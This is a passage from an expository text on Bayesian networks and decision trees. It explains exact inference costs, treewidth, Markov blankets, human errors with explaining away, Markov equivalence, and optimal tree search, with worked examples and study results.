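| **Total** | | **1** | | **0.14272** |

The two rows with flu add up to 0.06352. Dividing by the total gives $0.06352/0.14272\approx0.445$, so the cough raises the probability of flu from 10% to about 45%.

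Every additional disease doubles the number of rows. Seven diseases require 128 rows, more than the 100 or so operations at which Slack and colleagues suspect people begin to struggle. With 600 diseases there are $2^{600}$ rows, far too many for any computer to list.

Heckerman's method, Quickscore, avoids listing them. The probability that the patient has no cough is a product with a factor for the leak and one for each disease:

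$$0.95\times(0.9+0.1\times0.4)\times(0.95+0.05\times0.2)=0.85728.$$

Subtracting this from one gives 0.14272, the same total as in the table. With 600 diseases, this calculation would have 601 factors, while the table would have $2^{600}$ rows.

The shortcut requires more calculation when a patient has several findings. To find the probability that a patient has both a cough and a fever, we start with 1, subtract the probability of no cough and the probability of no fever, and add back the probability of neither. This calculation has four terms, and each additional finding that is present doubles the number of terms. Findings that are absent add very little work.

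This difference arises because, when a finding is present, evidence for one possible cause lowers the probability of the others. If the coughing patient turns out to have bronchitis, the probability of flu falls from 45% to 11%, because bronchitis already explains the cough. We therefore can't assess the two diseases separately. If the patient has no cough, the probability of flu is about 4% with or without bronchitis.

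On a Macintosh II, Quickscore could usually handle nine positive findings in less than a minute. But the median case in a set of difficult published cases had 36 positive findings, which would require about 69 billion terms. Jaakkola and Jordan (2011) estimated in *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* that Quickscore would take an average of 50 years per case on late-1990s computers.

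Better algebra has moved this limit. Takikawa and D'Ambrosio found exact answers for 16 other cases, with 8 to 26 positive findings, in 43 to 450 minutes each. Biologists now use noisy-OR networks to infer which proteins are in a sample from the fragments they detect. According to *NORI* (2026), which introduces faster software for this task, calculation becomes slow when these networks reach hundreds of thousands of nodes.

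*ProbMedTOD* (2026), which describes a system that asks patients about their symptoms, takes another approach and assumes that one main disease is responsible for a patient's condition. With 600 diseases, the system then compares 600 possibilities instead of $2^{600}$. The arithmetic is much easier to follow, but the system can't conclude that a patient has both flu and bronchitis.

### Why some large networks are easy to calculate

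Computers can handle many large networks without a special rule such as noisy-OR. Suppose the weather on each of 20 days depends only on the weather the day before, and we want the probability of rain on the last day. We can calculate it without listing all $2^{19}=524{,}288$ possible sequences of rainy and dry days that come before.

Instead, we can work forward one day at a time. If the probability of rain on one day is 0.3, and rain follows a rainy day with probability 0.6 and a dry day with probability 0.2, then the probability of rain on the next day is

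$$0.3\times0.6+0.7\times0.2=0.32.$$

After this step we can forget the earlier day. The whole calculation takes 19 steps with two multiplications each.

This method is called variable elimination. *Exact or approximate inference in graphical models* (Peyrard, Cros and colleagues, 2015) traces its efficiency to the rule that $ab+ac=a(b+c)$, which replaces two multiplications with one. Each step removes a variable and leaves a table over the variables it was connected to. In the weather example, this table involves only one day. If the variable were connected to 20 others, the table would have over a million entries.

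Removing variables in a bad order can create large tables that a better order would avoid. A network's treewidth measures the size of the largest table that even the best order creates. To find it, we ignore the directions of the arrows and join any two parents that share a child. We then remove the variables one at a time, joining each variable's neighbours to one another as we remove it, and note the largest number of neighbours that any variable had when we removed it. The treewidth is the smallest such number across all possible orders.

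The chain of days has a treewidth of one. The sprinkler network has a treewidth of two, because we can remove "slippery", which has one neighbour, then "wet", which has two (rain and the sprinkler), and no variable we remove after that has more than two.

Peyrard and colleagues emphasise that exact calculation is limited by treewidth rather than by the number of variables. With the best elimination order, the work grows in proportion to the number of variables but exponentially with the treewidth. A computer can therefore easily handle a chain of a thousand days. For the difficult QMR-DT cases, Jaakkola and Jordan found that the largest group of variables all joined to each other had a median size of 151.5. A general method that ignored the noisy-OR structure would need tables with around $2^{151}$ entries.

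No known method performs exact inference quickly on every Bayesian network. In 1990 Gregory Cooper published a proof that the task is NP-hard, so a method that was fast on every network could also quickly solve many other problems for which no fast method is known. In *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010) showed that no general method can be fast on networks with large treewidth, if a widely held assumption about the difficulty of logic problems is true. Even finding a network's treewidth is NP-hard (*Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth*, 2014), although Peyrard and colleagues describe practical methods for finding an upper limit on it.

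These results are about the hardest networks, so a particular network may be easier. Approximate methods can give useful answers when exact ones are impractical, but a doctor can't check those answers by hand either.

### A readable graph with answers nobody can check

Kwisthout and colleagues say that network designers often limit the number of parents of each variable as a rule of thumb. This keeps every table short, but the calculation can still be large.

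A Bayesian network can have 400 two-valued variables arranged in a 20-by-20 grid, with arrows to each variable from its neighbours to the left and above. No variable has more than two parents, so the probability tables contain only 1,521 numbers and none has more than four rows. A patient reader could examine the entire network in an afternoon. But the grid's treewidth is at least 20, so variable elimination can create a table with more than a million entries, whatever order the variables are removed in.

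Such a network is decomposable in Lipton's sense but not simulatable. A nurse could still follow one patient's path through a large decision tree, but even a single answer from the grid may combine information from all 400 variables.

A specialist can therefore confirm that each part of a network makes medical sense and still be surprised by its conclusions. The specialist has to rely on software to tell whether a surprise comes from a faulty table or from correct inference from many facts.

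### Which variables does a reader need?

Someone who wants to predict only one variable may be able to ignore most of the network. A variable's Markov blanket consists of its parents, its children, and the other parents of its children. Once we know the values of everything in the blanket, the remaining variables provide no further information about the one we want to predict.

In the sprinkler network, the blanket of "rain" contains the season (its parent), "wet" (its child), and the sprinkler (the other parent of "wet"). The sprinkler belongs there because a wet pavement is weaker evidence of rain when the sprinkler is on. If we know these three values, learning that the pavement is slippery doesn't help us predict rain.

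In a chapter of *Machine Learning for Data Science Handbook* (Rokach, Maimon and Shmueli, 2023), Boaz Lerner presents the Markov blanket as a way to select features while accounting for how they affect one another. If a network has 1,000 variables but the target's blanket has only six, a reader can concentrate on those six. The number of available features then matters as little as it does in a decision tree that never tests most of them.

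This works only if we know the value of every variable in the blanket. If some are unknown, variables further away can matter, and the calculation again involves sums over unknown values. For example, if nobody has checked whether the pavement is wet, the fact that it is slippery becomes evidence of rain.

Also, the blanket is small only if the network has few arrows near the target. bnlearn's *Small Networks (&lt;20 nodes)* (2022) includes a network about the quality of Tuscan grapes with 15 variables and 55 arrows. On average, a variable's blanket contains 11.2 of the other 14 variables, so the reader can ignore only about three.

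In QMR-DT, a disease has an average of 76 possible findings, and each finding has an average of nine other possible causes. The Markov blanket of a typical disease could therefore include a large share of all the other diseases. A doctor usually doesn't know which of those the patient has.

Pradhan and colleagues found a way to show a smaller network that still accounts for the diseases left out. Their program adds the effect of each hidden disease to the leak. If we hide bronchitis in the cough example, the leak rises from 0.05 to $1-0.95\times0.96=0.088$, and the probability of flu given a cough is still 45%. But if bronchitis also causes a fever, the smaller network may give a different answer for a patient with both a cough and a fever, because two separate leaks can't represent a shared hidden cause.

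### When every feature counts

Naive Bayes is a network with a very simple drawing and tables, but it gives the reader no features to ignore. It has one variable for the class, such as "high risk", with an arrow from the class to every feature. The features have no other parents, so the model assumes that they are independent of each other once we know the class. The probability of class $c$ is then proportional to

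$$P(c)\prod_i P(x_i\mid c),$$

where $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$.

With two classes and $n$ two-valued features, the model needs only $2n+1$ numbers. The 19 variables that the San Diego researchers recorded would require 39 if each had two values. The calculation is also short, with one multiplication per feature for each class. But every feature is a child of the class, so the Markov blanket of the class contains all of them.

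The heart-attack tree uses at most three facts about a patient, while naive Bayes would use all 19, or all 1,000 if the hospital added the 981 useless laboratory readings. The factors for a useless reading should be almost equal for the two classes, but hundreds of small differences, arising by chance in the data, could together change the answer.

Naive Bayes can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a positive result on blood test A is four times as likely in patients who have it as in those who don't. A positive result raises the probability of the disease to about 31%. If test B almost always gives the same result as A, it adds hardly any information, but naive Bayes treats B's result as independent evidence and raises the probability to 64%. Each factor is correct on its own, so a reader who checked them separately would not find the error.

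Despite these problems, Lerner describes naive Bayes as surprisingly accurate and says it is often the default choice in industry. The evidence is less favourable in *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults* (Heckerman, 2013), which compared three models on 20 difficult published medical cases, many involving patients with more than one disease. The simple Bayes model tended to give diseases much too low a probability, perhaps because a single class variable can hold only one disease at a time. The noisy-OR model came closest to the reference diagnoses but still differed from them substantially.

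## Do people read a Bayesian network correctly?

Someone who can't check a large network's arithmetic can still look at its drawing, but in experiments people often draw the wrong conclusion from a network of only three variables. If an algorithm learned the network from data, some of its arrows might fit the data just as well if they pointed the other way.

### Rain, the sprinkler and a wet pavement

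Suppose we drop the season from the sprinkler network, so that rain and the sprinkler are independent. Each has a probability of 0.3, either one always wets the pavement, and nothing else does. The pavement stays dry only if there is neither rain nor sprinkler, which has probability $0.7\times0.7=0.49$, so it is wet with probability 0.51. If we see that it is wet, the probability of rain rises from 0.3 to

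$$P(\text{rain}\mid\text{wet})=\frac{0.3}{0.51}\approx0.59.$$

Now we learn that the sprinkler was on. The pavement would be wet with or without rain, so its wetness is no longer evidence of rain, and the probability of rain falls back to 0.3. If we had learned instead that the sprinkler was off, we could be certain that it had rained.

This fall from 0.59 to 0.3 is called explaining away. The same thing happened to the coughing patient, whose probability of flu fell from 45% to 11% when the doctor found bronchitis. Two independent causes become dependent once we know their common effect has occurred. The drawing has no arrow between rain and the sprinkler, so to recognize this dependence a reader has to know what it means for two arrows to meet at "wet".

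### Can people explain away?

In *Explaining away*, Liefgreen, Tešić and Lagnado (2018) tested 197 people online with a network of coins and light bulbs. A bulb lights if at least one of its two coins lands heads, just as either rain or the sprinkler is enough to wet the pavement. Participants read a description of the network and saw a graph of it, which the researchers updated whenever they revealed the state of a coin or bulb.

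Some participants had two coins and one bulb. Others had three coins and two bulbs, with the middle coin connected to both bulbs. The researchers asked whether each new fact made heads more likely, less likely or neither, and then asked for a probability. The last two columns of the table give the share of participants who got the direction right on every question of that kind.

| Network | Chance of heads | What a lit bulb implies about a coin | What one coin implies about another when the bulb is lit |
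|---|---|---|---|
| Two coins, one bulb | 50% | 6% | 2% |
| Two coins, one bulb | 20% and 10% | 43% | 26% |
| Three coins, two bulbs | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Three coins, two bulbs | 10% or 20% | 30% | 4% |
| Guessing | | 11% | 4% |

Between 81% and 100% of participants in each group correctly answered that one coin had no bearing on another when nobody knew whether the bulb was on. They made mistakes once they knew the bulb was lit. In the group with 20% and 10% coins, learning that the 10% coin had landed heads should have lowered the probability that the other coin had landed heads by 51 points, from 71% to 20%, but the average answer fell by only 14 points. When a bulb was lit and one of its coins had landed tails, the other coin must have landed heads, so the correct answer was 100%. The average answers ranged from 67% to 83%.

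The choice of coins may have made people seem worse at this than they are. Many participants never changed their starting probabilities, including 76% of those with two fair coins. Liefgreen and colleagues suggest that these people took "probability" to mean the coin's tendency to land heads, which stays the same whatever the bulb does. They doubt that this is the full explanation, because some people who knew the probability should rise still gave poor estimates, such as 50% for every coin.

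The larger network was not clearly harder. The two groups with two coins averaged 33% and 44% across all the questions, and both groups with three coins averaged 34%. These differences were not statistically significant. Random answers would have scored about 24%, so scores had little room to fall as variables were added.

The larger network did allow a longer chain of reasoning. Suppose all three coins are fair and both bulbs are lit. Learning that the first coin landed heads lowers the probability of heads for the middle coin from 80% to 67%, because the first coin already accounts for one of the bulbs. The middle coin is now less likely to account for the second bulb, so the probability of heads for the third coin rises from 60% to 67%. Only 4% of people in one group and 8% in the other answered all the questions of this kind correctly, which is no better than guessing.

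### Does experience with real cases help?

People might do better if they could see how often the variables occur together. In *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?*, Rottman and Hastie (2015) showed 51 students a diagram of three variables in the human body, such as the amounts of three neurotransmitters, and 32 individual cases. The students then estimated how many of 20 new people would have a high level of one variable, and earned 8 cents for each correct answer.

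In one of the diagrams, two causes shared an effect. The table gives the probability that one of the causes was high.

| What the students knew | Correct answer | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| The effect was high | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| The effect and the other cause were high | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| The effect was high and the other cause was low | 1.00 | 0.69 |

The first two average answers are in the wrong order. After finding one cause, the students thought the other was more likely, when they should have thought it less likely. In another version of the experiment with more extreme probabilities, students did better but still didn't lower their estimates enough.

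People may make these mistakes partly because the correct change in probability is often small. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, told 37 people about three types of mosquito that carry the same fever, and asked only whether a new fact made a bite from one type more likely, less likely or neither. If a patient had the fever, finding a bite from another type lowered the correct probability by about 4 percentage points on average, and 35% of answers were right, close to the one in three expected from guessing. Ruling out a bite from another type raised the correct probability by 16 points, and 66% of answers were right.

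In the coin experiment, people who should have lowered an estimate by 51 points lowered it by only 14, so small changes can't account for all the errors. But none of the three experiments recruited specialists, and a doctor may well do better with familiar diseases than these participants did with coins and imaginary mosquitoes.

### What does a missing arrow mean?

According to Scutari's *Understanding Bayesian Networks with Examples in R* (2017), the arrows missing from a Bayesian network matter as much as the ones drawn, because the graph's main role is to express conditional independences.

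Rottman and Hastie's students also worked with a chain, in which a first variable affects a second and the second affects a third. No arrow runs directly from the first to the third, so the first is irrelevant to predicting the third once we know the second. If the second was high, the third was high with probability 0.75, whether the first was high or low. The students' average estimates of this probability were 0.78 when the first was high and 0.59 when it was low. Across all the diagrams, 44 of the 51 students tended to give higher estimates when an irrelevant variable was high.

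David Heckerman and colleagues at Microsoft found a different misunderstanding when they used Bayesian networks to show people patterns in data. *Consistent Dependency Networks* (2000) describes a network about visitors to a website, with arrows from age and gender to income. Untrained users understood that age and gender help to predict income, but they wondered why no arrows ran from income to age and gender, since income helps to predict them too. They were also usually surprised that age and gender are dependent once we know someone's income, just as rain and the sprinkler are dependent once we know the pavement is wet.

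Users often understood the network accurately if the researchers told them that the arrows represented causes. Confusion arose when the researchers had no good grounds for calling the relationships causal and could describe them only as predictive. The researchers could teach people the correct reading, but users often lost interest before learning it. Heckerman, Chickering and colleagues (2013, dating from 2000) add in *Dependency Networks for Collaborative Filtering and Data Visualization* that even experts sometimes have trouble identifying a variable's Markov blanket.

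### Dependency networks

Heckerman and colleagues responded by drawing the blanket directly. In a dependency network, a variable's parents are its entire Markov blanket, so that

$$P(x_i\mid \text{parents of }x_i)=P(x_i\mid \text{all the other variables}).$$

If no arrow runs from one variable to another, the first doesn't help predict the second once we know the other variables. In the website example, arrows run both ways between each pair of income, age and gender.

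A drawing of a dependency network is easier to interpret than one of a Bayesian network, but more crowded. If ten diseases can cause one finding, a Bayesian network needs ten arrows. A dependency network needs 55 two-way links, because it joins the finding to every disease and the diseases to each other. The software that Heckerman and colleagues built has a slider that adds the arrows gradually, roughly from the strongest relationship to the weakest. It can also show a decision tree for each variable instead of a long probability table, so a reader may still have to read large trees.

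The algorithm learns each variable's tree separately, which is fast, but the probabilities may contradict one another. These contradictions did little harm to accuracy when the researchers used dependency networks and Bayesian networks to recommend television programmes, web pages and news stories. The Bayesian networks were slightly better, by an average of 4% of their advantage over recommending the most popular items. For questions that a single tree can't answer, the usual method is repeated random sampling, which may be slow, according to *Mean Field Inference in Dependency Networks* (2011).

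Dependency networks can't represent causes, because a cause and its effect predict each other and so get arrows in both directions. Heckerman and colleagues based their case for dependency networks on several years of experience with users. They did not report a controlled comparison of how well people read dependency networks and Bayesian networks.

### Different arrows for the same data

The Microsoft researchers were right to be careful about calling their arrows causal, because different graphs can fit the same data equally well. Rottman and Hastie's experiment contains a neat example. They used the same 32 cases for a chain, $X\to Y\to Z$, and for a common cause, $X\leftarrow Y\to Z$. This was possible because

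$$P(x)\,P(y\mid x)\,P(z\mid y)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y)\,P(z\mid y).$$

The left side is the formula for the chain, and the right side is the formula for the common cause. They are equal because $P(x)P(y\mid x)$ and $P(y)P(x\mid y)$ are two ways of writing the probability that $x$ and $y$ occur together. In both graphs, and in the reversed chain $X\leftarrow Y\leftarrow Z$, $X$ and $Z$ are independent once we know $Y$. Graphs that encode the same independences are called Markov equivalent, and no amount of observational data can distinguish between them without further assumptions.

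The choice matters to anyone who wants to act on the network. Suppose $X$ is the level of serotonin, $Z$ is the level of dopamine, and a drug keeps serotonin high in everyone. In these 32 cases, each variable is high half the time and matches its neighbour 75% of the time. If the chain is correct, the drug will raise the share of people with high dopamine from 50% to

$$0.75\times0.75+0.25\times0.25=62.5\%.$$

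If the common cause is correct, the share will stay at 50%, because serotonin has no effect on the other two.

Data can reveal the graph in which two arrows meet, $X\to Y\leftarrow Z$, because it makes $X$ and $Z$ independent until we know $Y$ and dependent afterwards. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved in 1990 that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they join the same pairs of variables and have arrows meeting in the same places, counting only the places where the arrows come from two variables that are not themselves joined.

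With three variables we can count all the cases.

| Pairs of variables joined | Possible graphs | Groups that data can tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 |
| **Total** | **25** | **11** |

Of the 24 possible graphs of three variables with at least one arrow, data can determine the direction of every arrow in only three. In each of these, two variables have arrows pointing to the third but no arrow between them.

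Larger networks often contain some arrows whose direction can be determined from data and others whose direction can't. In the original sprinkler network, data could show that rain and the sprinkler both point to "wet", because those arrows meet. The arrow from "wet" to "slippery" is then fixed too, since reversing it would create new meetings. But data couldn't rule out a graph in which rain influences the season and the season influences the sprinkler. Readers would reject that graph immediately because they know that rain doesn't change the season, but they would have no such knowledge about three unfamiliar proteins.

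### Searching for the best graph

An algorithm that learns a network also has to choose from an enormous number of graphs. The mathematician Robert Robinson found a formula in the 1970s for the number of graphs without cycles on $n$ variables:

$$a_n=\sum_{k=1}^{n}(-1)^{k+1}\binom{n}{k}2^{k(n-k)}a_{n-k},\qquad a_0=1.$$

Here $k$ is a number of variables without parents. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose them. Each chosen variable may or may not have an arrow to each of the remaining $n-k$ variables, which can form any of $a_{n-k}$ graphs among themselves. The alternating signs correct for counting the same graph more than once. For three variables the formula gives $36-12+1=25$.

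| Variables | Possible graphs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 25 |
| 4 | 543 |
| 5 | 29,281 |
| 10 | about $4.2\times10^{18}$ |

A computer that checked a million graphs per second would need more than 130,000 years to check every possible graph of ten variables. Cleverer methods avoid checking them all, but David Maxwell Chickering proved in 1996 that finding the best-scoring network is NP-hard, even when each variable has at most two parents. In the handbook edited by Rokach and colleagues, Boaz Lerner suggests this difficulty may be one reason few machine-learning researchers took up Bayesian networks.

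Many programs therefore start with one graph and repeatedly add, remove or reverse an arrow, keeping changes that improve the score. They may stop at a graph that no single change can improve, even though a higher-scoring graph exists. Starting from a different graph could produce different arrows, and a reader can't tell from the final drawing which ones would change.

### When does an arrow show a cause?

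Researchers still often hope to learn causes from data. *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (Heckerman, 1996) lists predicting the consequences of an intervention among the advantages of these networks. Lerner argues that Bayesian networks show causal paths that other models hide. He adds in a footnote that researchers who rely on observation alone must either assume there are no hidden variables or learn about them from the data.

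A hidden variable can create a misleading arrow. In the version of the sprinkler network with a cloudy sky, rain is less likely when the sprinkler is running, because both depend on the sky. If nobody had recorded the sky, an algorithm would find a strong relationship between rain and the sprinkler and would probably draw an arrow between them. A reader who interpreted that arrow as causal might conclude that turning on the sprinkler prevents rain.

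Causal readings also usually assume that independence in the data means there is no causal link, rather than several effects that happen to cancel out. The earlier example of two gene variants breaks this assumption, because both variants affect the outcome but neither is related to it on its own. An algorithm that tests variables in pairs would leave out both arrows.

The sample must also be representative. If a hospital admits people who have either of two unrelated diseases, the diseases will be related among its patients, for the same reason that rain and the sprinkler are related when the pavement is wet. Experiments and knowledge from outside the data can settle some of these questions. For example, we know that a person's income can't change their age.

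### Explaining a network in words

Because people have trouble with both the arithmetic and the arrows, researchers have built tools that explain a network and its conclusions. Carmen Lacave and Francisco Javier Díez reviewed these tools in 2002 and sorted them by what they explain. Some explain the network itself, some explain the reasoning that led to a conclusion, and some explain the evidence by looking for the most likely account of what was observed.

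One early tool explained changes in probability in ordinary sentences. *Explanation of Probabilistic Inference for Decision Support Systems* (2013, dating from the 1980s) reports a small test of whether this helps people account for how common something was to begin with. In the earlier blood-test example, a positive result raises the probability of disease from 10% to 31%, but someone who ignored the initial 10% would answer 80%. Most people in the control group made this kind of mistake, while those who saw the explanation gave answers noticeably closer to the correct one. The paper describes the experiment as only indirect evidence about the tool.

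A more recent method, presented in *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (2021), breaks the reasoning into steps from cause to effect, steps from effect to cause, and steps in which one cause changes the evidence for another. One option for describing this last kind, known as explaining away, is to say first what would follow without the other cause and then what follows with it. For the pavement, the explanation might read: "The wet pavement would normally suggest rain. But the sprinkler was on, so rain is less likely." The paper tests the method on ASIA, a lung-disease network with 8 variables, and on ALARM, which has 37. The tests compare the probabilities implied by the arguments with exact ones, so they measure whether the explanations are faithful to the network, not whether people understand them.

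*Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for deciding which pieces of evidence an explanation should discuss together. For example, wetness and the sprinkler belong in a single argument about rain because the effect of one depends on the other. The algorithm lists the separate arguments from strongest to weakest, so a reader could stop after the first few. In a test in the medical domain, users rated these explanations as significantly more useful than those from an existing method. Users can find an explanation useful and still misjudge the probability, so the coin experiment would be worth repeating with explanations like these.

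People can find the drawing of a Bayesian network easier to understand than a written explanation. *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?* (2021) compared several formats in a survey of 20 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about Bayesian networks. The network itself and a format based on scenarios tied as the easiest to understand, with 11 votes each, while 8 people found the written explanation the most confusing. Several thought its language was unnatural. But some complained that nobody had explained what the arrows meant, so people who found the drawing easy may not have read it correctly.

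### Showing only the relevant part

Showing people less of the network may help more. In *Less is more*, Kleinberg and Marsh (2023) asked people to choose the best action in everyday situations, such as raising money for a cat's surgery or saving for retirement. Some people saw a full causal diagram with 12 variables and 12 to 16 arrows, others saw only the part relevant to the question, and others saw no diagram. None of the diagrams included probabilities. A second experiment replaced the small diagrams with full ones with the relevant part in orange. Each experiment had 300 participants.

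| What people saw | Correct choices, first experiment | Correct choices, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No diagram | 59% | 66% |
| Full diagram | 60% | 65% |
| Only the relevant part | 73% | not tested |
| Full diagram with the relevant part highlighted | not tested | 81% |

The full diagram contained everything people needed, but it helped them no more than having no diagram. Its twelve variables were already too many for it to be useful without guidance, even though nobody had to calculate anything. Kleinberg and Marsh also found that adding a little irrelevant information to the short diagrams made people's choices worse.

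These results somewhat overstate the benefit of the short diagrams, because the researchers defined the correct choice by the same causal path that those diagrams displayed. In real use, someone, or some software, would have to work out which part of the diagram was relevant. Highlighting also did not help significantly in a separate test with an unfamiliar subject, a dance contest between aliens.

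Shortening a diagram can also change which remedy people prefer. In another of the experiments, people advised a man named Daniel who wanted to lose weight. The short diagram showed a chain in which seeing food advertisements affected his diet, which affected his weight. Without a diagram, 96% of people advised him to add vegetables to his cooking and 1% advised him to fast-forward through television commercials. With the short diagram, 44% advised skipping the commercials. In a simple chain like this, changing the diet is more likely to work, because skipping the commercials helps only if it improves what Daniel eats.

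## Can better algorithms keep trees both small and accurate?

A shorter model is easier to read, but it is useful only if it is still accurate. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and readability must conflict, though many researchers believe that the most accurate models have to be complicated.

Rudin's claim has conditions. The data must be structured, as in a table of patients and their measurements, and the features must be naturally meaningful. Once researchers have prepared such data carefully, Rudin argues, logistic regression and short lists of rules often do about as well as neural networks, random forests and boosted trees. (Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their answers.)

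Part of the evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, using messy records that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. The researchers gained more by interpreting their results, noticing errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and trying again. The most accurate models they found used only a few meaningful features.

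Rudin's other main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 facts about each person. According to Rudin, a list of three rules is equally accurate:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
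3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

If no rule applies, the list predicts no arrest. Using fewer features also makes clerical mistakes less likely. If clerks get each fact wrong 1% of the time, about 73% of forms with 130 facts will contain an error, compared with 3% of forms with three facts.

Both examples come from fields Rudin has worked in, so we can't infer from them how often simple models do as well as complicated ones. The second is also less impressive if no method can predict arrests well, because then a complicated model can't do much better than a simple one.

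Rudin objects to comparisons that are unfair to decision trees, such as comparing a neural network from 2018 with CART, a tree-learning algorithm from 1984. A fair test would use the best small trees that anyone can build, and CART often fails to find them.

### How greedy tree building misses a good pair of questions

CART is greedy. It always picks the question that gives the largest immediate improvement and never changes it later, so it can miss the earlier rule that patients do badly if they have exactly one of two gene variants.

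Suppose there are 400 patients, 100 with each combination of variants, and the hospital also has a blood test that predicts the outcome correctly for 70% of the patients in each group. Half of all patients do badly, so the initial Gini impurity is 0.5. Asking about either variant leaves it at 0.5, while asking about the blood test lowers it to $1-0.7^2-0.3^2=0.42$.

CART therefore starts with the blood test. In each of the two resulting groups, neither variant helps on its own, so a greedy tree of depth two stays at 70% accuracy. A tree of the same depth that split on both variants would classify every patient correctly. With a third level, CART might find the right splits by chance, but its tree would have eight leaves instead of four and a useless first split.

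Such mistakes become more likely as the true rule gets more complicated, because CART has to choose more good splits in a row. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) measured this using artificial data generated from random trees. CART's accuracy fell sharply as the true trees got deeper, even though the amount of data increased in proportion to the number of leaves. A method that searched for the best whole tree stayed close to 100% accuracy.

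### How many trees are there to search?

Suppose an algorithm has to find the best tree in which every path asks three questions about three different yes-or-no features. With $p$ features available, the first question can be about any of them. Each of the two questions on the next level can be about any of the other $p-1$, and each of the four questions below those can be about any of the remaining $p-2$. The number of possible trees is therefore

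$$p\,(p-1)^2\,(p-2)^4.$$

The table gives the numbers for three depths.

| Available features | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 810 | 3.3 million | $1.9\times10^{13}$ |
| 100 | 980,100 | $9\times10^{13}$ | $7\times10^{29}$ |

A computer checking a million trees per second could get through all the depth-three trees for 10 features in about three seconds, but it would need nearly three years for 100 features. Irrelevant features enlarge the search as much as relevant ones, although the finished tree may ignore them. A numerical feature such as age enlarges the search further, because each possible cut-off counts as a separate yes-or-no feature.

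In 1976 Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved that finding the best tree within a size limit is NP-hard. The limit makes the problem hard. Van der Linden and colleagues point out that without one, an algorithm can fit its training data as well as possible by splitting in any way until no further split is possible. The proof does not rule out fast methods for shallow trees. At a fixed depth of three, the number of trees grows roughly as the seventh power of the number of features, far slower than doubling with every feature.

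### How an exact search discards most trees

Exact methods find the best tree without building every one. A well-known example, GOSDT (Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees), minimises the number of mistakes plus a penalty for the tree's size. These methods use branch and bound, which means they divide the search into branches and discard a branch once they can prove that no tree in it beats the best one found so far.

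Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no features, each question costs as much as ten mistakes, and the best tree so far makes 90 mistakes with three questions, for a total cost of 120. The search for a better tree of depth three might go like this:

1. **Choose a first question and treat the two groups separately.** The best way to divide one group doesn't depend on what happens in the other. Each group has 950,796 possible arrangements of questions, so the algorithm has about 1.9 million arrangements to consider instead of 900 billion pairs of them.
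2. **Stop early where a question can't pay for itself.** If a group would have only eight mistakes as a leaf, another question would cost ten and could save at most eight. The group becomes a leaf.
3. **Discard the first question if its minimum cost is too high.** Suppose the algorithm works out that the left group costs at least 105. The right group would have 300 mistakes as a leaf, so it needs at least one more question, which costs ten. With ten for the first question, the total is at least 125. Since this exceeds 120, the algorithm can skip all 950,796 arrangements for the right group.
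4. **Reuse earlier answers.** The patients who are over 62.5 and have no tachycardia form the same group whichever of the two questions came first. The algorithm stores the best tree for that group and looks it up the next time.

When every branch has been searched or discarded, the best remaining tree is provably optimal. The second and third steps use lower bounds like those in *Literati* (Upadhya and Cohen, 2026), which describes a newer exact method. Some algorithms strengthen these bounds by looking for patients with identical features but different outcomes. Any tree makes the same prediction for all such patients, so it must be wrong about some of them.

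These savings make shallow trees practical, but computing time still rises steeply with depth and the number of features. Van der Linden and colleagues tested STreeD, an exact method from 2023, on 100,000 cases. It found the best tree of depth four in minutes with 250 yes-or-no features, but took more than two hours with 300.

Upadhya and Cohen ran several exact methods on 24 datasets, each with fewer than 500,000 cases, with a limit of one hour per run. The table shows how often two of the methods finished their proofs. STreeD considered only a limited set of cut-offs for each feature, while ConTree considered every possible cut-off.

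| Maximum depth | STreeD finished | ConTree finished | Average time for STreeD | Average time for CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99% | 96% | 170 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| 4 | 92% | 54% | 414 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 5 | 65% | 33% | 1,694 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
| 6 | 38% | 25% | 2,445 seconds | 0.16 seconds |

### Shortcuts for larger problems

One way to save time is to search only the top of the tree thoroughly. Varun Babbar and colleagues did this in 2025 with an algorithm called SPLIT, which builds the lower levels greedily. With 100 features, there are 980,100 ways to choose the questions on the top two levels, compared with $7\times10^{29}$ full trees of depth four.

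Looking ahead even a little can correct the mistake in the gene example. If an algorithm tries every first question and completes each tree greedily, it will build a tree that starts with one of the two variants. The other variant then separates the patients perfectly, so the greedy step picks it. But the algorithm could still miss a combination of features that matters only near the bottom of the tree.

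SPLIT is faster than a full search but much slower than CART. In *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026), Park, Choi and colleagues timed it on 21 datasets with a maximum tree depth of four. SPLIT averaged 1.5 seconds on datasets with fewer than 1,000 cases and about two minutes on those with 10,000 to 100,000. On the slowest dataset it took two and a half hours, while CART took 1.5 seconds.

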